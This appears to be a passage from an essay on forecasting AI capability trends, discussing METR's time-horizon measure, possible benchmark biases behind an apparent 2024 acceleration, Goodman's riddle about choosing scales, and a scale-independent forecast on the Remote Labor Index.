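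Some of the exponential growth in AI time horizons may come from how the time people need increases with difficulty. A problem that is slightly too hard for someone can take them many times as long as one they can handle. METR's outside contractors took up to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code, but few people would call the maintainers 18 times as able. If human times multiply with each equal step in difficulty, an AI system that improves by equal steps will have a time horizon that grows by equal factors.

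The tests can also create an apparent acceleration. Becker doubts that reinforcement learning fully explains why METR's trend steepened around 2024. He suspects that METR's tasks have become more like the ones companies use for training, that some of the harder tasks suit AI systems because the systems can check their score as often as they like, and that luck may have played a part, since there are only about 20 useful data points. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on its index, but newer benchmarks also concentrate on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the skills reasoning models were trained for. Two measures with the same bias would agree even if overall progress had been steady.

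Goodman's riddle applies here because the same test results fit different patterns depending on whether people count minutes, doublings or benchmark points, and the results alone do not show which pattern to extend. This choice affects the argument over the S-curve, since a horizon that rises by the same number of minutes each month looks steady on an ordinary axis but appears to slow down on a logarithmic one.

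Forecasters can avoid some of this by predicting results that do not depend on the scale. In May 2026, for instance, Marcus guessed that Mythos would complete fewer than 20% of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs. Anyone can check this guess by running the benchmark, whatever they think the vertical axis of METR's chart should be.
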